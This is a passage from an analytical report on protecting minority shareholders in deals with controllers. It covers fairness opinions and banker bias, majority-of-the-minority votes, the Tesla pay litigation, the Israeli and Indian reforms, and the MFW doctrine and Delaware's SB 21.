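| Bank's fee | 5 million | 5.5 million | 0 | 9% |
| Shareholders' gain | 100 million | 150 million | 0 | 33% |

If the risk is 20%, the shareholders should hold out, but the bank would prefer that they didn't. A bank that receives a fixed fee only if the deal closes never gains from holding out.

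Bankers can reasonably argue that a bank that calls every price fair will eventually lose clients or face lawsuits, and that if shareholders reject the deal, the bank loses any fee that depends on closing. Boards usually prefer such fees. Bankers and deal lawyers also argue that the public sees only favourable letters because a board that learns its bank can't support a price will renegotiate or drop the deal before the bank writes a letter. This must sometimes happen, but outsiders can't count the deals dropped this way.

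A bank's hope of future work is harder to deal with than its fee. After a freezeout, the controller still owns companies that borrow, issue shares and buy other businesses, while the minority shareholders are gone and will never hire a bank together again. This gives banks a reason to favor the controller, so Bebchuk and Kahan doubted that a flat fee would solve the problem. A completed merger also brings a bank more business than an abandoned one, and the managers who want the merger choose the bank, negotiate its pay and sometimes select the definition of fairness. In one case, a bank was due $250,000 for its opinion and another $150,000 if the company made the opinion public, which a company is unlikely to do with an unfavorable one.

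It therefore matters a great deal who hires the bank. When managers with a stake in the deal choose it, they control its fee and its chances of being hired again. A special committee can take that control away from them by choosing the bank itself, and can agree on a fee that is due whether or not the bank finds the deal fair. For the same reason, Delaware's attorney general had a separate financial adviser for the review of OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization. A committee cannot stop a bank from hoping for future work from the controller, although it can choose one that gets little work from that source. Nor can it stop managers from supplying bad forecasts, and even an honest banker using Dole's misleading forecasts would have got the value wrong.

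American regulators chose to require disclosure. FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, began work on a rule in 2004. According to the lawyer Cydney Posner's *SEC approves FINRA rule 2290 regarding fairness opinions*, FINRA worried that shareholders were not learning enough about banks' fees and their other dealings with the company, such as lending to it or underwriting its shares. The rule took effect in December 2007 and is now Rule 5150.

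FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions* requires a bank to include certain disclosures in its opinion if it expects public shareholders to see the opinion or a description of it. The bank must disclose whether any significant part of its pay depends on the deal closing, and any material paid relationship with a party to the deal that existed in the past two years or that both sides expect in future. It must also disclose whether it independently checked the company's figures and whether an internal fairness committee approved the opinion. If a bank uses such a committee, its members must include people from outside the deal team.

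The rule requires disclosure but does not restrict the practices themselves. A bank may still accept a fee that depends on closing, and it need not check the company's figures or use a fairness committee. The disclosure duties also apply only where there are public shareholders, so investors in a private company, or a nonprofit that owns part of one, have to ask for the same information themselves.

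### Do the fees bend the numbers?

Calomiris and Hitscherich tested what they called the jaundiced view of bankers, which holds that banks approve low bids when their fees depend on closing. If so, shareholders should get higher premiums when more of the fee is fixed. They studied 170 friendly cash takeovers worth more than $100 million, announced between 1994 and 2002. The average premium was 50.5% in the deals with the largest fixed share and 58.9% in the deals with no fixed fee, the opposite of the prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference arose because a high price raises the percentage fee and so shrinks the fixed share. Correcting for this raised the 50.5% figure to 55.7%.

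They also looked at whether the banks favoured buyers. The premium averaged 53.4% in the 30 deals where the target's bank had worked for the buyer before, and 54.9% in the rest. They found no evidence that buyers had corrupted the banks.

This result is careful, but it covers only ordinary takeovers. The sample excluded management buyouts, leveraged buyouts and going-private deals, in which a company's insiders or other affiliates take it off the stock market. Those are the deals in which the people hiring the bank are most likely to want a low price. In 102 of the 170 deals studied, there was also an auction or more than one interested buyer, so competition helped ensure a fair price, as a fairness opinion is supposed to do.

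Later studies of the fee itself mostly agree with them. *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?* (Cain and Denis, 2010) examined mergers from 1998 to 2005 and found that the accuracy of a bank's valuation was unrelated to whether its fee depended on closing. Eaton and colleagues found no significant link between such fees and discount rates. In 29 of the deals they studied, one target had hired several banks on different terms, which makes for a good comparison because the company is the same, and the banks' rates were nearly identical.

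The claim that success fees lead banks to give low valuations does not hold up well, but this does not show that the banks are unbiased. In 83% of the deals in the Eaton sample, the bank that wrote the opinion also earned a fee on closing, and a bank on a flat fee was still usually chosen by the company's managers. If the pressure comes mostly from whoever hires the bank, as Bebchuk and Kahan thought, comparing the two fee structures cannot detect a bias that both groups of banks share.

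Managers benefit from a low price in a management buyout, so these deals can show whether banks' valuations favour them. Eaton and colleagues found that banks in these deals used a cost of equity 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points higher than in other takeovers, after allowing for the company's size, volatility and other traits. With the average rate of 15.25% and 3% growth, that increase cuts the estimated value by 25% to 31%, which can make a low price look fair.

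The companies in buyouts may also be riskier in ways that the statistics miss, and the study found only weak signs that higher discount rates went with lower premiums. But a gap this large is hard to explain by risk alone, and it is in the direction the managers would want.

### Lawsuits and lower valuations

A newer study shows bankers adjusting valuations for another reason. In *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation* (2024), the accounting professor Benjamin Yost describes work with three colleagues on mergers completed from 2000 to 2015. They suspected that boards use fairness opinions partly as protection against shareholders who sue because the price was too low. If so, bankers should give lower valuations when the risk of lawsuits is greater, because a lower valuation puts the agreed price near the top of the "fair" range.

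Two legal changes in Delaware in 2007 raised that risk by making it more attractive for shareholders to demand appraisal, in which a judge sets the value of their shares in place of the merger price. The researchers compared how valuations changed for targets incorporated in Delaware and for those incorporated elsewhere, the same method Restrepo used for tender offers. To measure bias in the choice of peer companies, they ranked the group each bank picked against all the groups it could have picked from the same industry.

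For Delaware targets relative to the others, the ranking of the chosen peers fell by 16.2% of its average, and the ratio of the discounted cash flow value to the deal price fell by 5.2%. Court rulings in 2015 and 2016 then made merger lawsuits much rarer in Delaware, and valuations went back to about their earlier level. This reversal is much stronger evidence that the lawsuits affected valuations than a single correlation would be.

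The drop was larger in buyouts and going-private deals. It was also larger where the chief executive took part in the negotiations and the board had not appointed a special committee. Shareholders seem to have received less as a result. Premiums for Delaware targets rose by about 3.1% overall after 2007, but the rise came from deals where the bank had chosen higher-valued peers. Premiums fell slightly where it had chosen lower-valued ones. So the legal change that strengthened shareholders' remedy against low prices also gave some boards a reason to make those prices look better.

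Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this in *Peer selection and valuation in mergers and acquisitions*. They found that targets' banks favour large, fast-growing peers with high valuations, apparently to negotiate a higher price. Both findings can be right, because a bank may pick highly valued peers when it is bargaining with an outside buyer and lower-valued ones when the board is worried about a lawsuit or the managers want the price to look generous. In either case, the valuation is partly meant to support what the client wants.

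### What shareholders and boards can learn from a biased number

Bank valuations can be biased and still be informative, according to *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012), Matthew Cain's account of research on more than 500 valuations. Cain, who also co-wrote the buyout study that linked committees to higher premiums, compared the valuations with share analysts' recommendations, which tend to be slightly too optimistic but still help investors who adjust for the bias.

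The size of the bias depends on which side hired the bank. In his dissertation, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, Cain found that buyers' banks valued targets significantly above the offer price on average, while targets' banks were right on average. The later account qualified this slightly, because on some measures the targets' banks were too pessimistic. Company A, like Southern Peru, is a buyer, and its controller wants it to overpay. An optimistic valuation is bad for its shareholders because it would justify the price.

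Cain and Denis found that when companies published fairness opinions, share prices moved in line with the gap between the bank's valuation and the offer, which suggests that investors found the valuations informative. They also found that leading banks produced more accurate valuations than lesser ones, so a committee gains something by hiring a leading bank.

The market's reaction shows only that investors believed the valuations. In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (2019), Matthew Shaffer tested whether they were right to, which is difficult because a company that has been sold no longer has a share price. He studied a small set of deals from 2006 to 2016 that collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, after the valuations were public. The targets stayed on the stock market, and those with higher valuations went on to earn higher abnormal returns, even among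 targets that had lost the same premium. For completed deals, he used the buyer's later performance to estimate what the target had been worth to it. The bank's valuation again helped to predict this, beyond what the target's earlier share price could.

He also found that banks adjust their assumptions to fit the price. When the negotiated premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks raised their discount rates by about 0.1 points. In a typical valuation, that lowers the implied premium by about 1.5 points, or 30% of the reduction needed to fully justify the lower price. (In the example above, raising the rate from 10% to 10.1% lowers the value from 1,429 to 1,408.) The effect weakened over the period, which Shaffer thinks is probably due to the criticism of Goldman's work in the Southern Peru judgment. The published version, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company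 Takeovers?* (2024), includes both parts of the finding.

It is less clear whether fairness opinions benefit shareholders. *Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80% of targets and 37% of buyers obtained an opinion from 1994 to 2003. Targets' opinions made no difference to deal outcomes. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, but their shares did 2.3% worse when they announced the deal, especially if the premium was high. *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Makhija and Narayanan, 2007) found that shareholders on both sides reacted less favourably to deals in which the advising bank also gave the opinion, though this effect was weaker when the bank had a strong reputation. The paper's evidence also suggested that boards buy opinions for legal protection.

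These results have the same weakness as the comparisons of deals with and without committees. A buyer's board does not need a fairness opinion, and it is more likely to pay for one when it expects trouble. Investors may have been marking down doubtful deals, and may only have learned from the opinion which deals the directors doubted. Liu (2015), a dissertation on mergers from 1996 to 2011, tried to correct for this. After the correction, the harm disappeared and there was some evidence that opinions helped shareholders on both sides. The markdown therefore reflects investors' suspicion more than any damage the opinions did.

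The evidence supports using a fairness opinion as a source of information, mainly about targets and mainly when the reader compares it with other valuations. The evidence gives little reason to expect an opinion to stop a bad deal. Bankers have too much freedom in choosing assumptions, and researchers found the largest distortions in buyouts by insiders, where a committee most needs an independent answer.

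A committee can improve its chances of getting a reliable valuation by asking early, because a bank cannot fit its assumptions to a price that nobody has negotiated yet. The most useful valuation in the Southern Peru case was the one Goldman presented in June, before the parties had agreed on anything. The same would apply to a safety assessment modelled on a fairness opinion. The committee can also hire a second bank. Liu (2020), in *The Information Provision in the Corporate Acquisition Process*, studied takeovers from 1996 to 2013 and found that targets were more likely to get a second opinion when the managers or the first bank had a serious conflict, and that second opinions had a significantly positive effect on shareholders' wealth. But two banks working from the same managers' forecasts can still make the same mistake, and if they disagree, the directors have to decide which to believe.

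## Approval by a majority of the minority shareholders

Minority approval lets the minority shareholders decide for themselves, rather than having only committees and banks act on their behalf. The vote excludes the controller and the controller's allies.

### Counting the votes

An American merger normally needs the support of more than half of a company's outstanding shares, as Bubb, Catan and Spamann explain in *Shareholder Rights and the Bargaining Structure in Control Transactions* (2024). If a controller who holds 40 of every 100 shares votes for a merger, it needs just over 10 of the other 60 shares to pass, or about one in six. If a majority of the minority must also approve, it needs more than 30 of the 60.

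In general, a controller with a stake of *c* per cent needs more than (50 − *c*) / (100 − *c*) of the minority's shares to win an ordinary vote:

| Controller's stake | Minority support needed in an ordinary vote | Minority support needed under minority approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 50% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 45% | 9.1% | 50% |
| More than 50% | none | 50% |

Raising the approval threshold helps little if the controller's own shares still count. Grupo México held 63% of the votes in Southern Peru, so even under a two-thirds requirement it would have needed less than 4 percentage points of the vote from the other shareholders, who held 37%.

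Many small shareholders never vote, so it matters whether the rule counts all the minority's shares or only the votes cast. Suppose the owners of 20 of A's 60 minority shares don't vote. If the rule counts all 60 shares, the deal needs more than 30 of the 40 votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If it counts only the votes cast, the deal needs more than 20. Under Delaware's 2025 statute, the Delaware General Assembly's *SB21*, the test is a majority of the votes cast by shareholders with no interest in the deal, and their vote must be "informed" and "uncoerced".

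### Informed and uncoerced

A vote is informed if the shareholders knew all the material facts. McCormick (2024), in *Tornetta v. Musk*, applied the usual Delaware test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. Material facts include the price, how the negotiators reached it, and their conflicts of interest. A company need not describe every meeting, and too much trivial detail can hide important facts. But if a company describes part of what happened, it must describe that part accurately and fairly.

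A vote is coerced if shareholders have a reason to accept the deal that has nothing to do with its merits. For example, suppose a company's shares are worth 30 each if nothing changes, and the controller offers to buy them directly from the minority shareholders for 27. The offer is conditional on the owners of most of the minority's shares accepting, and the controller announces that anyone who refuses will later have to sell for 20.

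| | Most of the others accept | Most of the others refuse, so the offer fails |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder who accepts gets | 27 | 30 |
| A shareholder who refuses gets | 20 | 30 |

Accepting never leaves an individual shareholder worse off and may save them 7, so they all accept 27 even though they would rather keep shares worth 30. Bubb and colleagues think the regulation of such offers has largely solved this problem. A milder version survives in freezeouts. The law professor Booth points out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Majority-of-the-Minority Voting and Fairness in Freezeout Mergers* that minority shareholders may accept a low offer for fear of holding some of the few remaining shares, which nobody will want to buy.

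A vote removes this trap because the result is the same for everyone. If the majority refuses, every shareholder keeps a share worth 30. But the controller can pressure voters too, for example by threatening to stop the dividend and take the company off the stock exchange if they refuse. The shareholders would then be choosing between 27 and perhaps 20. Alcatel put Lynch's committee in much the same position. The vote is free only if shareholders can refuse without becoming worse off than before.

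### What a vote can refuse and what it cannot win

In the original example, A's minority would vote against paying 150 for an asset worth 100, and so avoid a loss of 30. Now suppose that the asset is worth 120 to A and 100 to its owner, B. Two unconnected companies might settle on 110 and split the gain of 20. The controller, who owns all of B, can instead propose 119. The minority will probably approve, because its share of the gain is 0.6 if it approves and nothing otherwise.

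Bubb and colleagues showed this formally for the sale of a whole company. A manager owns a fraction *s* of a company worth 1, so the public shareholders' stake is worth 1 − *s*. The manager agrees a price *p* with a buyer and then offers the public shareholders an amount *a*. They can only accept or refuse, so they accept if *a* is at least 1 − *s*. The manager therefore offers 1 − *s* and keeps the rest, *p* − (1 − *s*). If the manager owns 40% and the price is 1.5, the public shareholders get 0.6, although their proportional share would be 0.9. The result is the same if the manager can keep making offers or if several buyers compete, since the manager keeps any increase in the price from competition.

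Thousands of shareholders cannot make a counteroffer, because few have enough at stake to pay for the analysis and none can speak for the others. In the model, nobody else bargains for them either, and courts do not stop the manager from taking more than a proportional share. Real shareholders are somewhat better off, because large funds can tell a board what price they would accept, and a committee can negotiate before the vote. But the model fits Cain and Davidoff's finding that requiring a minority vote made no significant difference to buyout premiums.

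Bubb and colleagues also concluded that a controller's advance promise to drop the deal if the minority refuses can leave the minority with less money, even though the promise gives it a veto. Suppose a freezeout would raise the company's value from 1 to 1.5, the minority owns 60%, and a court would award the minority its proportional share of 0.9 if the controller completed the deal without its approval. Minority shareholders will then turn down 0.6 and go to court. But if the controller has promised to drop the deal after a refusal, saying no leaves them with 0.6, so they will accept an offer slightly above that.

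This seems to contradict the lesson of *Lynch*, where the committee did badly because it could not stop the controller. Both results depend on what happens after a refusal. Lynch's committee faced a lower offer, whereas these shareholders would get a judge's valuation. The argument therefore needs lawsuits that are cheap and accurate enough to deter a controller.

Booth has more faith in the vote. Booth argues that a price approved by a majority is at least as high as the median price that the minority shareholders would individually have demanded. For example, if five shareholders with equal stakes would sell at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 35, an offer of 26 wins three of the five votes. Those who wanted 28 or 35 get less than they demanded, but investors who own many companies will get more than they demanded in other deals. The average demand here is 27, so the minority as a whole gets slightly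 too little, and the argument works only if high and low demands balance. These demands also depend on what each shareholder thinks the shares are worth, and may not include any part of the controller's gain from the deal, which Booth relies on a committee to bargain for.

### Tesla's 2018 pay award

On January 21, 2018, Tesla's board approved a pay plan that promised Musk options in twelve steps, each covering 1% of the company's shares. To earn all of them, he had to raise Tesla's stock market value from roughly $50 billion to $650 billion and meet targets for revenue or profit. The plan could pay him up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median plan at comparable companies. Musk and his brother stayed out of the board's decision, and the board made the plan conditional on approval by the other shareholders. On March 21, 2018, 73% of the votes cast were in favour, not counting the brothers'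 shares.

Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued in June 2018. After a trial, McCormick ruled on January 30, 2024 that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of this deal, although he held only 21.9% of the votes. The plan therefore had to meet the entire fairness test. An informed minority vote would have moved the burden of proof from the defendants to Tornetta, but she found that this vote was not informed.

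Tesla had told its shareholders that the members of its compensation committee were independent. One of them, Antonio Gracias, had done business with Musk for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, had known Musk for 15 years. At least four drafts of the document for shareholders mentioned a conversation on April 9, 2017, in which Musk proposed to Ehrenpreis the terms that the committee worked from for the next six months, but Tesla left it out of the final version. Musk later lowered his request, which he described as "me negotiating against myself", and the shareholders did not learn that nobody had bargained over the size of the award.

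The defendants replied that shareholders had known the economic terms, and that these mattered most. McCormick rejected this argument. A shareholder who thinks that independent directors negotiated hard over a price has less reason to examine it than one who knows that the chief executive named it himself. Nobody knows whether better information would have changed the nearly one third of yes votes needed to defeat the plan, but the legal test doesn't require proof that it would have.

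McCormick cancelled the plan. Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve it again, on the recommendation of a committee that had shrunk to a single director. This time they received the whole judgment. On June 13, 2024, holders of a majority of the disinterested shares at the meeting voted in favour. In December 2024 McCormick refused to change the result. She held that the defendants could not create new evidence after losing a trial, that a vote alone could not cure a controller's conflicted deal, and that the document sent to shareholders for the second vote was also misleading.

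The 2024 vote addressed the complaint that shareholders had not known about the directors' ties to Musk in 2018. But by then he had met all the targets, and Tesla had warned that a replacement plan might mean an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. Shareholders were now deciding whether to honour a promise after the work had made many of them rich, rather than what to offer for future work, as they had been in 2018. A shareholder could vote yes in 2024 and still think that the 2018 board could have got the same work for less.

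In its final ruling on December 19, 2025, *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan. All five justices agreed that cancelling it was the wrong remedy, because that left Musk unpaid for six years of work that nobody could give back to him. They had differing views on whether the defendants had breached their duties, so they left that undecided. They also did not rule on the effect of the second vote, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Tornetta, who by the end of the trial had asked only for the plan to be cancelled, won $1. His lawyers' fee fell from $345 million to $54.5 million, according to O'Connell (2025), a Delaware lawyer.

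The award still stood seven years after the vote, which a judge had found defective. Insiders can therefore face few consequences for a defect in the information given to shareholders if the deal has become too hard to undo by the time the courts finish. The same problem could arise if Tesla's shareholders vote on a merger with SpaceX.

### Countries that made the vote compulsory

American controllers usually choose whether to offer a minority vote, and fewer of them now do. As with committees, comparing deals with and without a vote is a weak test, since a controller who plans a generous deal has less to fear from one. Companies also rarely propose anything they expect shareholders to reject. Laws that require every controller to hold a vote allow a better test.

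Until 2011, an Israeli company that wanted to pay its controlling shareholder, or the controller's relatives, more than a small amount needed the approval of only a third of the minority shareholders, and only once. A law passed that year required approval by a majority of them, with a new vote every three years. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2019), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, collected the pay of about 4,900 executives at 554 listed companies from 2008 to 2015. They compared the change in pay for controllers and their relatives with the change for other executives, whose pay did not need the minority's approval.

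Controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without the reform. Their median pay stayed at about a million shekels, so the loss was mostly raises they did not get. But some took large cuts. Rami Levy, who controlled a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the vote, and his pay fell by 26%. Ilan Ben Dov's pay as chairman of a mobile phone group fell by 83%. Of the 773 approvals under the new rule, 36% came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of pay approval.

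Other controllers and their relatives dropped off the lists of best-paid executives that companies had to publish. The yearly rate at which they dropped off rose from 6% to between 9% and 12%, while the rate for other executives did not rise. The increase came from those who had missed a deadline for approval. About 50 stayed in their jobs for little or no pay, and executives from outside the controlling group replaced about 30.

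Companies could have distorted the comparison by raising other executives' pay to make the controller's pay look reasonable. Fried and colleagues found no sign of this. Other executives' pay rose by only 2%, while the average Israeli wage rose by 12%.

The three-year deadline probably explains much of the success. In Bubb and colleagues' model, shareholders who refuse get what they had before, but in Israel a refusal at the deadline cut the controller's pay to the small statutory amount, so the minority had something to bargain with. Before the reform, a controller who could not get a rise kept the old salary for as long as he liked.

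Controllers might have responded by taking money in other ways. Fried and colleagues had data on other related-party transactions (deals between a company and its insiders or their businesses) for 108 large companies. The value of these transactions relative to the companies' assets fell by slightly more than half, and dividends did not change much. There is therefore no sign that controllers rerouted the money, but the law made that difficult by also requiring minority approval for every related-party deal outside the ordinary course of business. Controllers could still avoid a vote if they could pass off a deal as ordinary business. Fried and colleagues also warned that they could not measure how much each transaction took from the minority, so deals could have become fewer but worse.

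India's reform followed the Satyam accounting scandal of 2009, which came to light partly through suspicious related-party deals. From 2013, Indian law required listed companies to put their material related-party deals to a vote that excluded shareholders connected to the other party. *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (Li, 2022) studied 348 of these resolutions from the first two years. More than a quarter of the votes cast were against the deal in 9.77% of them, while opposition reached that level in 0.56% of resolutions on other matters at the same companies. Opposition was stronger at companies with more related-party dealing and more foreign institutional investors, and weaker at more profitable ones.

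Most proposals therefore passed easily, but the larger effect was on what companies proposed. Related-party deals shrank as a share of assets at the companies the rule was most likely to affect, compared with other companies. The remaining deals also seem to have been better. At the affected companies, the association between related-party dealing and profits became more positive, as one would expect if the vote had removed abusive deals and kept useful ones. Share prices rose on news that made the rule more likely to pass, and foreign institutions later increased their holdings.

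The evidence from India that deals improved is weaker than the evidence that they shrank, because profits and related-party deals can move together for many reasons. In Israel, companies whose controllers took pay cuts did not become significantly more valuable, but executives' pay is probably too small a part of most companies' value for us to learn much from that. *Shareholder Voting and Corporate Governance Around the World* (Iliev, Lins and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern at companies from 43 countries outside the United States. Shareholders opposed more proposals where they feared that insiders would take their money, and more opposition was associated with more abandoned mergers and acquisitions.

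### Objections to a minority veto

A shareholder may hold out for more than a fair price. When a buyer needs each owner's agreement, an owner who expects the buyer to improve the company has a reason to keep the shares and let others sell. An owner can't do this in a merger vote, because the majority's decision binds everyone. The more serious worry is a large investor with enough shares to block the deal alone. If the owners of 20 of A's 60 minority shares don't vote, a hedge fund with 10 shares can block a deal that needs a majority of all the minority shares. Under Delaware's rule, which counts only the votes cast, the fund would need 20.

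But a fund that wins a higher price in a merger normally wins it for the other minority shareholders as well, and if it demands too much and the deal fails, it loses the premium on its own shares. It is dangerous mainly when it wants something else, such as a side payment or a better deal at another company it has invested in.

There is an opposite concern about people who buy shares after the announcement. Suppose a controller offers 27 for shares that traded at 20, and the price rises to 26. A patient shareholder who thinks the shares are worth 30 may still sell to a trader, because they doubt the others will reject the offer. The trader makes 1 if the deal closes and loses 6 if it fails and the price falls back to 20, so the trader votes yes. After enough of these sales, traders who don't care what the company would be worth in ten years decide the vote.

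Defenders can reply that the patient shareholders chose to sell, and that traders, unlike many small investors, do read the documents and vote. Some traders also oppose deals. *Appraisal Arbitrage and Shareholder Value* (Callahan, Palia and Talley, 2017) describes investors who buy shortly after an announcement mainly to demand a judge's valuation, a remedy for shareholders who oppose the deal. These points weaken the claim that traders approve every deal, but they do not help a shareholder whose reason for refusing would take years to show up in the price.

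Funds that own shares in both companies are harder to dismiss. Suppose B is also listed, and a fund owns 2% of A and 6% of B. If A overpays by 50, the formula for the controller's gain also applies to the fund, which gains 0.04 × 50 = 2. A fund that owns 4% of each neither gains nor loses, so it has no financial reason to oppose an unfair price. It does have a reason to oppose a wasteful deal, because if the asset is worth 100 to B and only 80 to A, the fund loses 4% of 20, whatever A pays.

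Such a fund has no tie to the controller, so a simple rule that excludes only the controller's allies will count its votes. If funds like this hold 15 of A's 60 minority shares and vote yes, the deal needs just over a third of the other 45. A board can ask large investors what they hold in the other company and check that the deal would also pass without their votes. This takes little effort, but the fund's motive may still be innocent, and excluding too many large investors leaves the decision to shareholders who seldom vote.

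The remaining objection is that a veto stops good deals as well as bad ones. Li worried that managers in India might avoid sensible but complicated transactions because shareholders could misunderstand them. The strongest evidence for the objection comes from China, which requires a separate minority vote on some proposals. Jin and Wu, in *The impact of the classified voting system on corporate investment*, found that under this system companies' investment responded less to profitability and their growth prospects added less to the value of their shares. They attribute this to companies having more trouble raising money. However, Chen, Ke and Yang (2013), in *Minority shareholders' control rights and the quality of corporate decisions*, had found that a 2004 Chinese rule on new share issues discouraged managers from proposing issues that would have reduced the company's value. Fried and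 colleagues criticised that study for having no comparison group of share issues outside the rule.

Both Chinese findings could be true, since a vote that discourages bad share issues may also delay good ones. In Bubb and colleagues' model, a vote never blocks a worthwhile deal, because everyone is assumed to know what the deal is worth and shareholders accept anything that beats the status quo. Jin and Wu found more damage at companies where outsiders knew less and mutual funds held fewer shares, which is where the assumption that everyone knows a deal's worth is least realistic. The rise in Indian share prices suggests that investors expected the benefits of a veto in India to outweigh this harm, at least for related-party deals. Such deals carry a high risk of abuse, and the company can usually find another supplier or buyer.

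## How courts and statutes reward the safeguards

American controllers who accept a committee that can reject the deal, or a vote that the minority can win, usually do so because conflicted deals tend to lead to lawsuits. Controllers who use these safeguards face an easier test in court and, since 2025, sometimes get full protection from claims of breach of duty.

The legal benefit courts give for each safeguard affects which ones controllers use. After *Lynch* in 1994, a freezeout by merger had to meet the entire fairness test whatever the controller did. Approval by a committee or by the minority only moved the burden of proof to the shareholders who sued. That helps a defendant when the evidence is evenly balanced, but the two sides still had to argue about the price at trial. Using both safeguards seemed to bring no more benefit than using one. In *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation*,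 Strine (2013) compared the controller to a teenager who may go to the movies if she finishes her maths or her English homework, and so will probably do only one.

Restrepo and Subramanian (2015), in *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes*, found that nearly all freezeouts by merger between 2001 and 2005 had a special committee, but only a third were subject to a minority vote. Lawyers told them that controllers had often added the vote to settle a lawsuit, because it let the shareholders' lawyers show they had won something and deserved a fee.

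### MFW and the price of lenient review

Ronald Perelman's holding company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43% of M&F Worldwide (MFW). In 2011 it offered the other shareholders $24 a share and said from the start that it would go ahead only if an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders approved. The committee chose its own lawyers and bankers, met eight times in three months and got the price raised to $25. That 4% rise was about half the percentage increase the Cox Communications committee won, though the final price was 47% above the market price before the offer. The minority approved the merger with 65% in favour, but some shareholders sued.

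Strine ruled for Perelman without a trial. He held that the business judgment rule applies to a freezeout by merger if it meets these conditions:

- The controller makes the deal conditional on both approvals from its first offer.
- The committee's members are independent.
- The committee can hire its own advisers and refuse the deal for good.
- The committee negotiates with proper care.
- The minority's vote is informed.
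- Nobody coerces the minority.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2014. Strine required both safeguards because a committee can bargain for shareholders who cannot bargain for themselves, and the shareholders' vote guards against a committee that is too weak or too friendly to the controller.

He withdrew the court's own review of the price for a more practical reason. He saw no evidence that it added anything for shareholders who already had both protections, and it made even weak suits worth paying to settle, because defendants had no way to end them early. Investors who own many companies ultimately pay for those settlements. Shareholders who vote no can usually still ask a judge to appraise their shares.

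A court can still value the shares itself when a deal uses both a special committee and a minority vote. *Special Committee Report* (Gooding, Regner and colleagues) describes VMware's purchase of Pivotal Software for $15 a share, when Dell Technologies controlled both companies. VMware's side argued that, because the deal used both safeguards, the judge should treat $15 as the most the shares could be worth. The judge refused and made her own valuation of $14.83, so in this case the negotiated price was about right.

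Controllers who failed to meet the conditions could still win if the price was fair. Howard Jonas controlled both IDT and Straight Path Communications when Straight Path settled a legal claim against IDT for $10 million. A committee approved the settlement, but a judge found in 2023 that Jonas had bullied its members. He also found that the claim was worthless because Straight Path had not given IDT proper notice of it, so Jonas owed only nominal damages.

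### Match Group and Senate Bill 21

MFW was about a freezeout, so it was less clear what a controller had to do in a deal that left the minority in place, such as company A's purchase of an asset from the controller's company B. In *In re Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the same rule applied to every kind of controller deal, so a controller who wanted lenient review needed both safeguards. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, note that the court said it was not changing the law, but the law firm Klehr Harrison, in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026), calls the ruling an expansion of entire fairness review.

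A listed subsidiary may have hundreds of contracts with its parent, and asking shareholders to vote on an office lease is slow and expensive. A company that skipped the vote had to be ready to prove in court that the lease was fair.

The ruling came in the same year as McCormick's first decision on Musk's pay and Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas. Hamdani and Kastiel (2026) describe the reform that followed as coming amid stricter court decisions and growing calls for companies to leave Delaware. According to the law firm Pomerantz's *Dexit Averted?*, 18 of the 28 companies that asked shareholders in 2025 to approve a change in their state of incorporation wanted to leave Delaware, most of them for Nevada. Delaware's legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on February 17, 2025, and the governor signed it about five weeks later.

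SB 21 rewrote section 144 of the Delaware Code to create three safe harbours, which are promises that shareholders cannot undo a deal or win damages for breach of duty if the company followed set procedures:

| Who is on the other side of the deal | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| A director or officer, but no controller | Approval by disinterested directors, or a vote of disinterested shareholders |
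| A controller, and the minority keeps its shares | Approval by a committee, or a vote of disinterested shareholders |
| A controller who is taking the company private | Both |

A deal that used neither safeguard is still protected from challenge if the defendants can show that it was fair. Federal securities rules define going private for a listed company. For an unlisted one, the Delaware Code applies the term to any deal with a controlling shareholder, such as a merger or a conversion, that cancels, buys or converts substantially all of the minority's shares.

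The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each is disinterested. The single director who recommended Musk's pay plan in 2024 would not qualify. The board must also expressly give the committee the power to negotiate and to reject the deal. Southern Peru's committee had no express power to negotiate, so it would also fail. Strine accepted that the committee had acted in good faith, so if the board's resolution had granted those powers, Grupo México would probably have escaped a $2 billion judgment unless the committee's timidity amounted to gross negligence.

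Listed companies also get help showing that their directors are independent. If the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, applied to the controller as if the controller were the company, judges must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. A shareholder can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The exchange's criteria mostly concern jobs, family and payments, so looser ties, like those judges considered in the Martha Stewart and Zynga cases, are harder to use against a director. Shareholders must also find out about such ties first, and SB 21 also narrowed their right to inspect a company's records.

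SB 21 also changed when a controller must commit to a minority vote. Under MFW, the controller had to promise it in the first offer. Now, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21*, the condition only has to be in place when the company submits the deal to shareholders. A controller who waits to promise the vote can offer it during bargaining in place of part of the price increase a committee demands, whereas one who promised it at the start can only offer more money.

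When a deal falls within a safe harbour, shareholders can still argue that it broke the company's charter or bylaws, or that someone knowingly helped a director to breach a duty.

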